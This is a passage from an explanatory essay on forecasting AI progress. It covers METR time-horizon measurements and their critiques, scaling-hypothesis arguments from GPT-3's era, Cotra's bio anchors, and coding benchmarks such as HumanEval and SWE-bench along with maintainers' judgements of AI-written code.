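| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

The last figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used new, harder tasks whose answers can still be checked. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months over the whole period from 2019 to early 2025.

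GPT-3's nine-second figure is approximate, partly because OpenAI no longer offered the original model and METR tested a replacement that OpenAI described as equivalent. It is also approximate because the tasks that take people less than a minute are single steps that mostly test what a programmer knows. The figure shows that GPT-3 knew some facts about programming, but it is little evidence of how GPT-3 handled a chain of steps.

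Under the compounding formula, if each second of human work were one step and no error could be repaired, a 9-second horizon would correspond to an error about every 13 steps, and a 27-hour horizon to one about every 140,000 steps, or 39 hours of work. Skilled programmers make mistakes far more often than once every 39 hours, and they finish long projects because they find and fix them. The best agents of 2026 very probably do the same.

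The same proportional increase in METR's time horizon does not always represent the same gain in ability. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) instead estimated this relationship from METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

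### Testing a constant failure rate

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for a task. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. It gives each agent a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. If an agent completes one-hour tasks half the time, it completes two-hour tasks a quarter of the time and three-hour tasks an eighth of the time. Ord found that this rule closely fitted the METR data of Kwa and colleagues. He suggested that longer tasks are harder because they contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. He left open whether the rule would hold for other kinds of task.

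Under the rule, an agent should reach 80% success on tasks about 0.32 times as long as its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For 99% success, tasks would have to be about 70 times shorter than the 50% horizon. METR has published both 50% and 80% horizons for many models, so the 80% prediction is easy to check.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate | 80% horizon published by METR | Published ratio |
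|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 9 seconds | 3 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.22 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | 12 seconds | 10 seconds | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 0.07 |

The prediction is roughly right for the two older models, especially given that METR rounded their horizons to whole seconds. For Claude Opus 4.6, it is more than four times too long. The table uses the first figures METR published for that model. A later correction lowered its 50% horizon to about 12 hours, which would raise the ratio only to 0.09 if the 80% horizon stayed the same. Kwa and colleagues had already found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25.

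A likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For example, an agent might face two equally common kinds of task, with a half-life of 100 hours on the easy kind and one hour on the hard kind. Its overall success rate falls to 80% on tasks of about 44 minutes, because it fails many of the hard ones. The rate doesn't fall to 50% until tasks take nearly five hours, because the agent still completes almost all the easy ones. The ratio of the 80% length to the 50% length is therefore 0.15, even though each kind of task follows Ord's rule exactly.

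METR's results for GPT-5 show this kind of mixture. METR put the model's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts at the same task would all have succeeded only once in 64 times, so something other than length must have decided most of the results. A 50% horizon therefore mostly means that some tasks of that length suit the agent and others don't, and retrying the ones that don't will often not help.

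An agent's ability to fix its own mistakes could also lower the ratio. If the agent is most likely to fail early, by misunderstanding the task, and can fix most of its later mistakes, its chance of failure per minute falls as it goes on. METR's figures alone are not enough to distinguish this effect from the effect of differences between tasks.

The very low ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 may also be partly due to how METR fits its curves. METR's standard method fits a separate slope for each agent, which is hard to estimate for a model that succeeds at nearly every task. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope for all agents predicted unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures. A single slope makes the ratio between the two horizons the same for every model, so the apparent change from 0.22 to 0.07 disappears. The safer conclusion is that assuming a constant failure rate overstates how reliable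 recent agents are on short tasks, by an amount that is still uncertain.

### How reliable are the measurements?

People have completed few of the longest tasks under timed conditions. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update that enlarged the set to 228 tasks, includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of these, and the others rely on estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in the whole set lack valid human timings. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR itself warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks, and the harder tasks of November 2026 are a response to this problem.

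The human times in METR's 2025 study are also biased because METR averaged only the successful attempts. People failed nearly half of their attempts at the longer tasks. If only the fastest people finish a hard task, the average makes it look shorter than it would be for most professionals. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with the failures included, and the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also affect the doubling time.

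Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the human testers are a small and biased sample and that the tasks are contrived. METR accepts part of this. Its testers come to each task without background knowledge, as a new employee or a freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues tried some of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. AI agents performed in line with the contractors' times. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may therefore replace much less than a day's work by someone who knows the project.

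The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR moved from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty and the larger set is better overall. Statistical choices have smaller effects. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that fixing one mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

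Kwa and colleagues argue that the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate. A set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises the estimates for all models together, so the rate of growth stays about the same. This is a good answer to the charge that the growth is an accident of measurement, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a particular model can do a particular month-long project.

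### Does the trend extend beyond software?

Nearly all of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a 27-hour horizon on them is no evidence that a model can write a story that would take an author 27 hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months, on science questions, mathematics contests and software tasks, so the growth is probably not limited to METR's own tasks. But science questions and contest problems have definite answers too, so the comparison doesn't extend to work where success is a matter of judgement. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

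Kwa and colleagues also rated their tasks for "messiness", using 16 features such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. METR's follow-up work found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically.

The November 2026 update included tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from the same period as the 27-hour horizon, so a model can be good at long tasks with checkable answers and still be poor at shorter tasks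 without checkable answers.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's chart suggests. An extrapolation of METR's results put the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from an index that combines many benchmarks, and METR did not measure it directly. The gaps were smaller, at 33 and 41 times, when Naam compared estimates for the same models.

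Part of the remaining gap could come from requests that no agent could fulfil, an objection Naam also discusses. Staff may ask for something that depends on a missing file or on a decision nobody has made. If more than a fifth of requests at every length were like this, even an agent that did everything else perfectly would have no 80% horizon. The effect on an agent's 50% horizon would be much smaller. Under Ord's rule, it would shrink by only about a third if a fifth of requests were impossible.

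## Could anyone have predicted deep abilities from GPT-3's scores?

In 2020 nobody could extrapolate time horizons, because METR did not publish its measurements until 2025. To predict whether larger models would write large programs or novels, people had the benchmark scores of GPT-3 and seven smaller models from the same paper, and each model's prediction loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Loss had fallen steadily as models grew, and the boldest forecasts relied on it.

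### The argument from text prediction

The loss on one token is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and one eighth gives 3 bits. Researchers report the average over a large amount of text. This average can't reach zero, even for a perfect predictor, because a writer often has several good words to choose from.

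In 2021 nostalgebraist set out how enthusiasts got from falling loss to general intelligence:

1. Loss falls predictably as developers use more computation and more text. This takes no new ideas, so someone will do it.
2. Loss may keep falling until only the true randomness of text is left.
3. A model that reached that point would have a large share of all human abilities. People have written advanced mathematics textbooks and transcribed debates between leading economists, and predicting such texts perfectly takes the skill to produce them.
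4. Each affordable increase in scale brings enough new ability to matter.

The last claim is the one that allows a forecast. Without it, deep abilities might be guaranteed in theory and still be centuries away.

Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* makes the best-known case for the argument by describing what a model has to learn at each level of loss. Its loss figures are rough and are in bits per character.

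| Loss | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| 2 | How to write sentences that mean something |
| 1 to 2 | How to sound human for a few sentences |
| 0.7 | How to predict text as well as a person does |

Most of the fall in loss comes from simple patterns. Branwen illustrates a subtler pattern with a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" wastes one bit, or less than 0.02 bits per character over the whole sentence. Longer-range mistakes, such as forgetting that someone has died, barely affect the average. If remembering a death on page 10 of a novel saves a model ten bits on page 250, its average loss over the novel's roughly 550,000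 characters falls by about 0.00002 bits per character.

Branwen concluded that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that once a model has learned the easy patterns, it can improve only by learning the hard ones, such as cause and effect or the motives of a dozen people scheming at dinner. But the same figures show that a loss curve is a poor guide to novel writing, because a model can get very close to human-level loss and still make mistakes about which characters are alive.

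Before GPT-3, Branwen did not find the argument convincing either. It felt like a magic trick, because plenty of algorithms can solve any problem in theory but are useless in practice. Training might have needed more text than exists, or models might have kept absorbing facts and style without learning to reason. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because it could pick up tasks from a few examples and its loss still followed the trend set by smaller models.

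That trend follows a formula, in which *C* is the amount of computation used in training:

```
loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)
```

Ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about a tenth. The formula gives a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3 and 1.24, or 28% less, for a model trained with a thousand times as much computation. Branwen asked what a further drop of about 30% would bring, given how much GPT-3 had gained by halving GPT-2's loss. Branwen answered "I don't know" and knew of nobody else who did.

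GPT-3's loss only appears to be half of GPT-2's because Branwen's figure for GPT-2 is in bits and the formula gives nats, a unit 1.44 times as large. Finnveden puts the loss of a model of GPT-2's size at about 2.2 when both losses are in the same unit, so GPT-3's was only about a fifth lower. This correction helps Branwen's case, because it means a fairly small drop in loss brought all of GPT-3's new abilities.

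Branwen correctly predicted that loss would keep falling and that much larger models were affordable. Branwen also wrongly thought it unlikely that many organisations would change course because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. Within two years, several companies had trained models of similar size or larger. None of these predictions included a date by which a model would write a novel or a large program.

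### Why nostalgebraist expected less

nostalgebraist accepted the argument except for its last claim, that affordable increases in scale would bring much new ability. If the important abilities are in the final sliver of loss, reaching them might take not ten times as much computation but 10¹⁰⁰ times as much. Enthusiasts replied that GPT-3 was clearly smarter than GPT-2. nostalgebraist did not think that anyone had shown this, because prompting was such an unreliable way to measure ability.

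The training objective gave another reason for doubt. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives the right token, so doubling that probability lowers the loss by one bit, whether from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 100%. A model therefore lowers its loss more by becoming passable at something it did very badly than by perfecting what it already does well. nostalgebraist concluded that even small models can do a little of everything, and that larger ones mostly make the same mistakes less often.

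The forecast that followed, written in July 2021, was that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate the routine language tasks that people could almost imagine giving to GPT-3, but they would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. Their text would sound more like abstract reasoning, but their abstract reasoning would remain weak compared with their other abilities, and little would come of it. GPT-4 would still bring dead characters back to life, though slightly less often.

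In reply, janus pointed out that GPT-2 had trouble keeping track of physical objects, while GPT-3 had very little. Language models learn to imitate a famous author's style before they learn such basics, so a basic weakness in one model is poor evidence that larger ones will share it. janus also asked whether Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, had changed nostalgebraist's mind about abstract reasoning. It had not changed it much. Codex often did the right thing, but nostalgebraist could not rely on it to do any one thing every time.

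When the post appeared in November 2021, nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed it and had added notes to some of its claims. Besides the retraction prompted by P-tuning, one note qualified the claim that abilities almost never appear suddenly as models grow and that GPT-3's arithmetic was the only known exception. nostalgebraist had written this without knowing about BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied and often very hard tasks for language models. Its organisers had already shown two tasks on which scores jumped at around 100 billion parameters. nostalgebraist added no such note to the forecast about abstract reasoning.

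That forecast was wrong about what came next. Agents built on language models now complete software tasks that take skilled people more than a day, and long debugging tasks need a good deal of abstract reasoning. No one has cleanly tested whether the forecast holds for scale alone, because developers also added other kinds of training.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Neither Branwen nor nostalgebraist could convert a fall in loss into a measure of what a model could do. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden found a way to do this for short benchmarks.

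Finnveden took the few-shot results of the eight models that Brown and colleagues had tested and grouped them into 11 categories. He rescaled the scores so that 0% meant guessing and 100% meant the best possible result, which he put about 5% above the human baseline where there was one.

He then plotted each category against prediction loss instead of model size. All eight models had trained on the same 300 billion tokens, more than was efficient for the small ones. This made the small models unusually good for their size, so a trend line based on model size would have understated how much larger models improve when trained efficiently.

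The next step was to work out how much computation a lower loss would take. OpenAI had published scaling laws that give the expected loss for a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations if it uses each token once. For GPT-3 that is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³.

Finally, Finnveden had to assume a shape for the curve. A score cannot go above 100%, so he fitted S-curves, which rise slowly at first, fastest at the halfway point and slowly again near the top. He also fitted straight lines, because most categories looked roughly straight so far and there were too few scores near the top to show when the curves would level off. He thought the S-curves were the better guess and more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic.

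On these curves, near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times as much computation as GPT-3, which would cost about $1 billion in 2020 prices. Finnveden thought developers would more likely than not reach those scores with 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computation as GPT-3. That would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, but he expected better algorithms and cheaper hardware to cut the cost to $1 billion to $10 billion within five to ten years.

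A model fine-tuned to human level on a single benchmark would not have impressed him much, since it might have found a statistical shortcut. He would have been impressed by one model that reached human level on almost all the benchmarks with at most 100 examples of each. He expected such a model to be easy to adapt to customer service, scheduling, restaurant bookings, copy-editing, finding citations, summarising papers and writing routine code. No benchmark in the set tested programming, so he assumed that programming ability would improve in line with the other language tasks.

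He did not expect the same model to automate most of the economy. He wrote that none of the benchmarks tests the limits of human ability, and that no score on them would be much direct evidence that a model could make long-term plans or have new scientific ideas. His best guess was that a model with near-perfect scores would still be far worse than people at many important tasks. So the most detailed extrapolation of GPT-3's scores was not a forecast of deep abilities.

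### How the extrapolation did

Finnveden first checked the trend against Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens of text. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), he found that PaLM's average score was right on the trend. It did better than expected on SuperGLUE and worse than expected on trivia questions, pronoun puzzles and choosing the end of a passage.

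Finnveden put little weight on the match, because the average depends on how much each benchmark counts. PaLM's developers also reported improvements in their methods, which should have lifted PaLM above a trend based on 2020 methods. Researchers at DeepMind had just revised the scaling laws too, showing that OpenAI's laws underestimated how much text a model of a given size should be trained on, so developers could reach the same loss with less computation.

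In May 2023 Finnveden added GPT-4. OpenAI had published its results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks, and outsiders estimated that it used about 60 times as much computation as GPT-3. GPT-4 scored above the extrapolation on school science questions and below it on Winogrande and a reading test that involves arithmetic. On average it was again on trend, or slightly below after allowing for better methods.

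In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, fitted S-curves to the scores of weaker models and checked how well the curves predicted the scores of stronger ones. The data covered 36 model sizes from 11 families on BIG-Bench and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. For a model trained with ten times as much computation, the predicted average score was off by six percentage points. Results on individual tasks were much harder to predict. The error was under 10% for more than half of them but very large for some, because scores can stay flat and then rise steeply.

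Epoch AI also found that performance on a task can be predicted only once models have made some progress on it. In 2020 this ruled out predictions about writing large programs and novels, because scores that are all zero show no trend to extrapolate.

Measurements of task length would have been more useful. GPT-3 came 15 months after GPT-2, and METR's estimated horizon rose from 2 seconds to 9 over that time, doubling about every seven months. Extending that trend to November 2026 gives a horizon of five to six hours, compared with the actual 27. An error of a factor of five is fairly small when the horizon grew by a factor of more than 10,000, but the prediction came that close partly by luck. The trend is weak because it rests on only two points, and the GPT-2 figure is rounded. If the unrounded figure were anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, the prediction could be anywhere from 2 to 28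 hours.

### Cotra's horizon length

There was already a theoretical reason to expect performance on long tasks to lag behind performance on short ones. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced the idea of a task's effective horizon length in a draft report on when AI might transform the economy. According to the definition quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, this is how much data a model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change has made it better or worse at the task.

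Cotra gave examples of how long feedback can take in an interview with Filan (2021). A language model gets feedback after every word. A program learning the strategy game StarCraft may have to play for ten minutes before it finds out whether it has won, and a student may spend an hour on a mathematics problem before checking the answer at the back of the book. In evolution, an animal lives for years before it is clear whether it has reproduced.

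Unlike METR's time horizon, which describes a finished model, Cotra's horizon length is a property of the task, and it affects how much computation a model needs to learn it:

```
training computation = computation per second × horizon length in seconds × number of data points
```

In Cotra's model, the number of data points needed to train a network depends on the network's size, not on the horizon. Finnveden estimated that a person would take about a quarter of a second to process a token. Learning a task with a one-hour horizon would then take 14,400 times as much computation as learning to predict the next token with the same network. Cotra's central estimates for training a transformative model ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations, mainly because the horizon length was uncertain.

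If this model is right, GPT-3's scores could at best indicate how large a network must be to match people at tasks with quick feedback. No short benchmark could show how much it would cost to train such a network to run a month-long project. Finnveden used the scores to estimate this size and found that his curves approached perfect scores at roughly the network size Cotra considered most likely.

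By 2023, GPT-4 scored close to the maximum on the four benchmarks that Finnveden could check, but METR later estimated its time horizon at about four minutes. A forecaster who had predicted those scores perfectly would still not have known whether GPT-4 could do an hour's work.

The size of the gap that Cotra's model implies is more doubtful. Pablo Villalobos of Epoch AI examined the idea in *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* (2023). Balancing a pole on one's hand gives feedback in under a second, while running a company may not give it for months or years, so the horizons could differ by a factor of 100 million. But most of the useful feedback in running a company probably arrives much sooner, after a sales call or a bad month. A model can likewise do most of its learning on short tasks and then need only a little training on long ones, so applying the formula directly overestimates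 the training required. Villalobos also found horizon length very hard to measure and tentatively concluded that it was not practical for numerical forecasts.

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sees the supply of practice as more of a limit, because developers can't have a model found a billion companies the way they can have it predict a billion words. Later progress on software tasks fits both accounts. Software is well suited to practice because a model can try many problems and learn within minutes whether its code works.

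The obvious alternative to Cotra's indirect method was to list what AI could do at different dates and extrapolate. Cotra told Filan that she didn't do this because people could not agree on what to measure. Some argued that AI had automated only 0.1% of jobs and was a thousand years from automating the rest. Others thought that it had already solved vision, hearing and language, and that combining them would take only a few more years.

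Cotra's report centred its forecast on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) considers that date no longer plausible and traces the error mainly to one number. Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, based largely on a study of image recognition, and warned that this part of the model had the least research behind it. The actual gain was about 200% a year. With hardware and spending included, Cotra's figures implied that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold, a difference of nearly 700 times over six years.

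The choice between horizons of seconds, hours or years mattered less, because very high and very low estimates roughly cancelled out in Cotra's weighted average. Cotra predicted that the rate of economic growth would rise tenfold in the 2050s. That rise has not happened yet, so the forecast has not strictly failed. But the date looks too late, because the inputs grew much faster than Cotra assumed, and by 2022 Cotra had already moved it to 2040.

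### Forecasts about deep tasks themselves

Some forecasters asked about deep tasks directly. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would be able to write a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times bestseller list. Grace and colleagues report in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that the combined answer was a 50% chance by 2049. The survey came four years before GPT-3, so it shows what experts expected without GPT-3's scores as evidence. The bestseller list is also an imperfect measure of writing skill, because an author's fame or a book's novelty can make it sell well.

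In December 2024 Marcus, who had helped to collect GPT-3's failures, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on ten tasks, including some involving programming and novels. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write accurate and engaging obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
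| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who is not an expert |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can count as feasible even if nobody has done it. The system may be partly tailored to each task, but ten entirely separate systems would not count.

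If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. Assuming Brundage cares only about the money, he should accept those odds only if he is at least 91% sure of winning. Marcus and Brundage note that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not doubt on Marcus's part.

Brundage needs AI to succeed at eight of the ten tasks, so the seven easier ones are not enough without at least one of the other three, which are books, screenplays and discoveries. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 54 early forecasters gave him a 17% chance in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. On a related question, forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030.

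The bet has a year left to run. For the programming task, length is no longer the main obstacle, since Carlini's compiler was ten times as long as the bet requires. But an expert set up that project, and the judges will need evidence that a system can reliably write bug-free code for someone who could not have written or checked it.

Forecasts made after GPT-3 have mostly underestimated the overall pace of AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked predictions from the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters (people with strong records on other questions) did worst. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, and the heads of AI companies expected slightly too much. Todd had been more optimistic than most, yet he guessed that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard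 mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September. This large error is only weak evidence about forecasts of novel writing, because FrontierMath has checkable answers, whereas forecasters would first have to agree on what counts as a good novel.

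## How far has AI come in programming?

Programming is easier to test than novel writing because a computer can run a program and check its output against the right answer. These tests cover only part of a programmer's job, and much of the disagreement about AI's progress is about the rest.

### Coding exercises and software engineering

Suppose a clinic wants to let patients cancel appointments online. As a programming exercise, this might be a function that removes one appointment from a list, which a beginner could write in a few minutes.

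The real job starts with questions the clinic has not thought about, such as how late a patient can cancel, whether there is a fee, and who gets the free slot. The change also affects billing, the doctors' calendars and the reminder messages, which should not go to a patient who has cancelled. Three years later, a programmer who has never met the first one will have to change the rules, which takes an hour if they are all in one place and a week if they are scattered over a dozen files.

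Some of what a programmer needs to know is not in the code. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, describes old systems whose behaviour depends on temporary fixes, what long-serving staff remember and what other teams expect. An unsupervised agent in such a system may write code that works but has the wrong design and brittle tests.

### HumanEval and APPS

Early tests of language models used exercises. In 2021 Chen, Tworek and colleagues published *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced both a benchmark, HumanEval, and a model, Codex. Codex had 12 billion parameters, about a fifteenth as many as GPT-3, and OpenAI had trained it further on Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. HumanEval has 164 Python problems, which the researchers wrote by hand so that the answers would not be in the training data. In one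 of them, slightly shortened here, the model gets this:

```python
def solution(lst):
    """Return the sum of the odd elements in even positions.
    solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) ==> 12
    solution([3, 3, 3, 3, 3]) ==> 9
    """
```

One line is enough to complete it:

```python
    return sum(x for i, x in enumerate(lst) if i % 2 == 0 and x % 2 == 1)
```

The description does not specify whether positions are numbered from zero or one, but the first example shows that it must be zero, because otherwise 5 and 7 would be in odd positions. A computer scores each answer by running it on inputs the model has not seen, about eight per problem, and accepts any program, however it is written, as long as every output is right.

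APPS, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues also released in 2021, has 10,000 problems from programming websites, half for training and half for testing. The problems range from beginners' exercises to contest problems. The table shows the share of problems each model solved.

| Problems | GPT-3 | Codex, one attempt | Codex, best of 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0% | 28.8% | 72.3% |
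| APPS, introductory | 0.2% | 4.1% | 20.2% |
| APPS, interview level | 0.03% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| APPS, competition level | 0% | 0.02% | 1.1% |

GPT-3 scored zero on HumanEval, but it could write simple programs from descriptions, even though nobody had trained it to. Chen and colleagues had noticed this, and it was one reason they built Codex. Training on code clearly mattered more than size, however. On the introductory APPS problems, an open model about 65 times smaller than GPT-3 solved 3.9% after fine-tuning on the benchmark's training half.

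### What a hundred attempts measure

The last column of the table counts a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts passes the tests. Codex solved the list problem above on about 17% of its attempts, which gives it an 84% chance of at least one success in ten. It solved another HumanEval problem, about decoding a scrambled string, on only 1 in 200 attempts, which still gives it a 39% chance of at least one success in 100.

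To estimate such scores, Chen and colleagues had the model write *n* = 200 programs for each problem and counted the number that passed, *c*. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is then

```
1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs out of *n*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen programs are wrong. A model that is right on 10 of its 200 tries at every problem would score 5% with one attempt and more than 99.9% with 100.

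A score like that is useful only to someone who can tell which of the 100 programs is right. HumanEval has hidden tests for this, but a programmer with a new problem does not. Chen and colleagues measured the difference with a version of Codex that they had trained further on short functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. When they used the tests to choose from 100 programs, it solved 77.5%, but when they chose the program the model had given the highest average probability, it solved only 44.5%. A reliable check therefore added 33 points without any change to the model. Developers later used such checks in training too, through reinforcement learning on code that a computer can test.

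### SWE-bench

In 2023 Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced SWE-bench, which tests models on real projects. They searched 12 popular Python projects for bug reports and feature requests that programmers had already resolved, and kept those where the accepted change came with new tests. The model gets the report and the project's code as it was before the change, and has to edit the code. The edited code must pass the new tests and the older tests that the edit could have broken. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, solved about 2% of the 2,294 tasks.

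Many SWE-bench tasks were too unclear to solve or had unreasonable tests, so in 2024 OpenAI had programmers select 500 without these problems. The result, SWE-bench Verified, became the main benchmark for programming agents. Its tasks require finding the right place to edit in a large project, a real part of engineering that HumanEval doesn't test. But Epoch AI notes that they are mostly simple bugs in a few well-known projects, and the programmers who reviewed them estimated that about nine in ten would take an engineer less than an hour. By removing vague reports, OpenAI also removed the unclear requirements that make much real work hard.

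None of these benchmarks is now a good guide to the limits of the best systems:

- **HumanEval:** Several models scored above 90% in 2024, which left almost no room to tell their successors apart.
- **APPS:** New contests are a better test of this kind of problem, because nobody can have trained on them. In September 2025 OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest. The best human team solved 11.
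- **SWE-bench Verified:** Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80.9% in November 2025. Some of the rest may be impossible to solve fairly, since OpenAI has found tests that accept only the original programmer's way of fixing a problem. The original fixes are also public, so contamination is likely. GitHub still describes the benchmark as the industry standard but also uses SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks need broader changes.

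### Would maintainers accept the code?

An edit that passes the tests can still be bad work. It might copy the same lines into three files, ignore the project's conventions or break something that no test covers. On open-source projects, a programmer proposes an edit as a pull request, and the maintainers decide whether to merge it into the project.

METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and showed them 296 pull requests written by AI agents using five models from 2024 and 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each pull request. They decided whether they would merge each one and, if not, gave the main reason.

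They also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions and accepted only 68%, although all had been good enough to merge at the time. Some of this disagreement must come from individual reviewers' judgement, so METR expressed the models' results as a share of that 68%. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted score is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the test scores. Some of the rejected solutions were badly written or did not follow the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but maintainers rejected most of the extra solutions for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality.

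METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because they had one attempt each, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems with style. On the other hand, the comparison favoured the models because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, and a real pull request would need tests. The sample was small and the changes were short, with the average human solution about 17 lines long. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, so "about half" is not an estimate for the agents of late 2026. The result does show that a test score can be far from a maintainer's judgement, even on small bugs.

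In May 2025, Microsoft engineers began using a Copilot agent on the core code of .NET, a widely used software platform. Microsoft describes the project as one of the most complex and closely examined in open source, with millions of lines of code. It reports that in ten months the agent made 878 pull requests (proposed code changes) and the team merged 535 of them, or 61%. This figure is not comparable to METR's because Microsoft's engineers chose the tasks and could give the agent feedback and ask for changes. But they were deciding whether to accept code they would remain responsible for, while METR's maintainers made only hypothetical decisions.

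### Does AI make experienced programmers faster?

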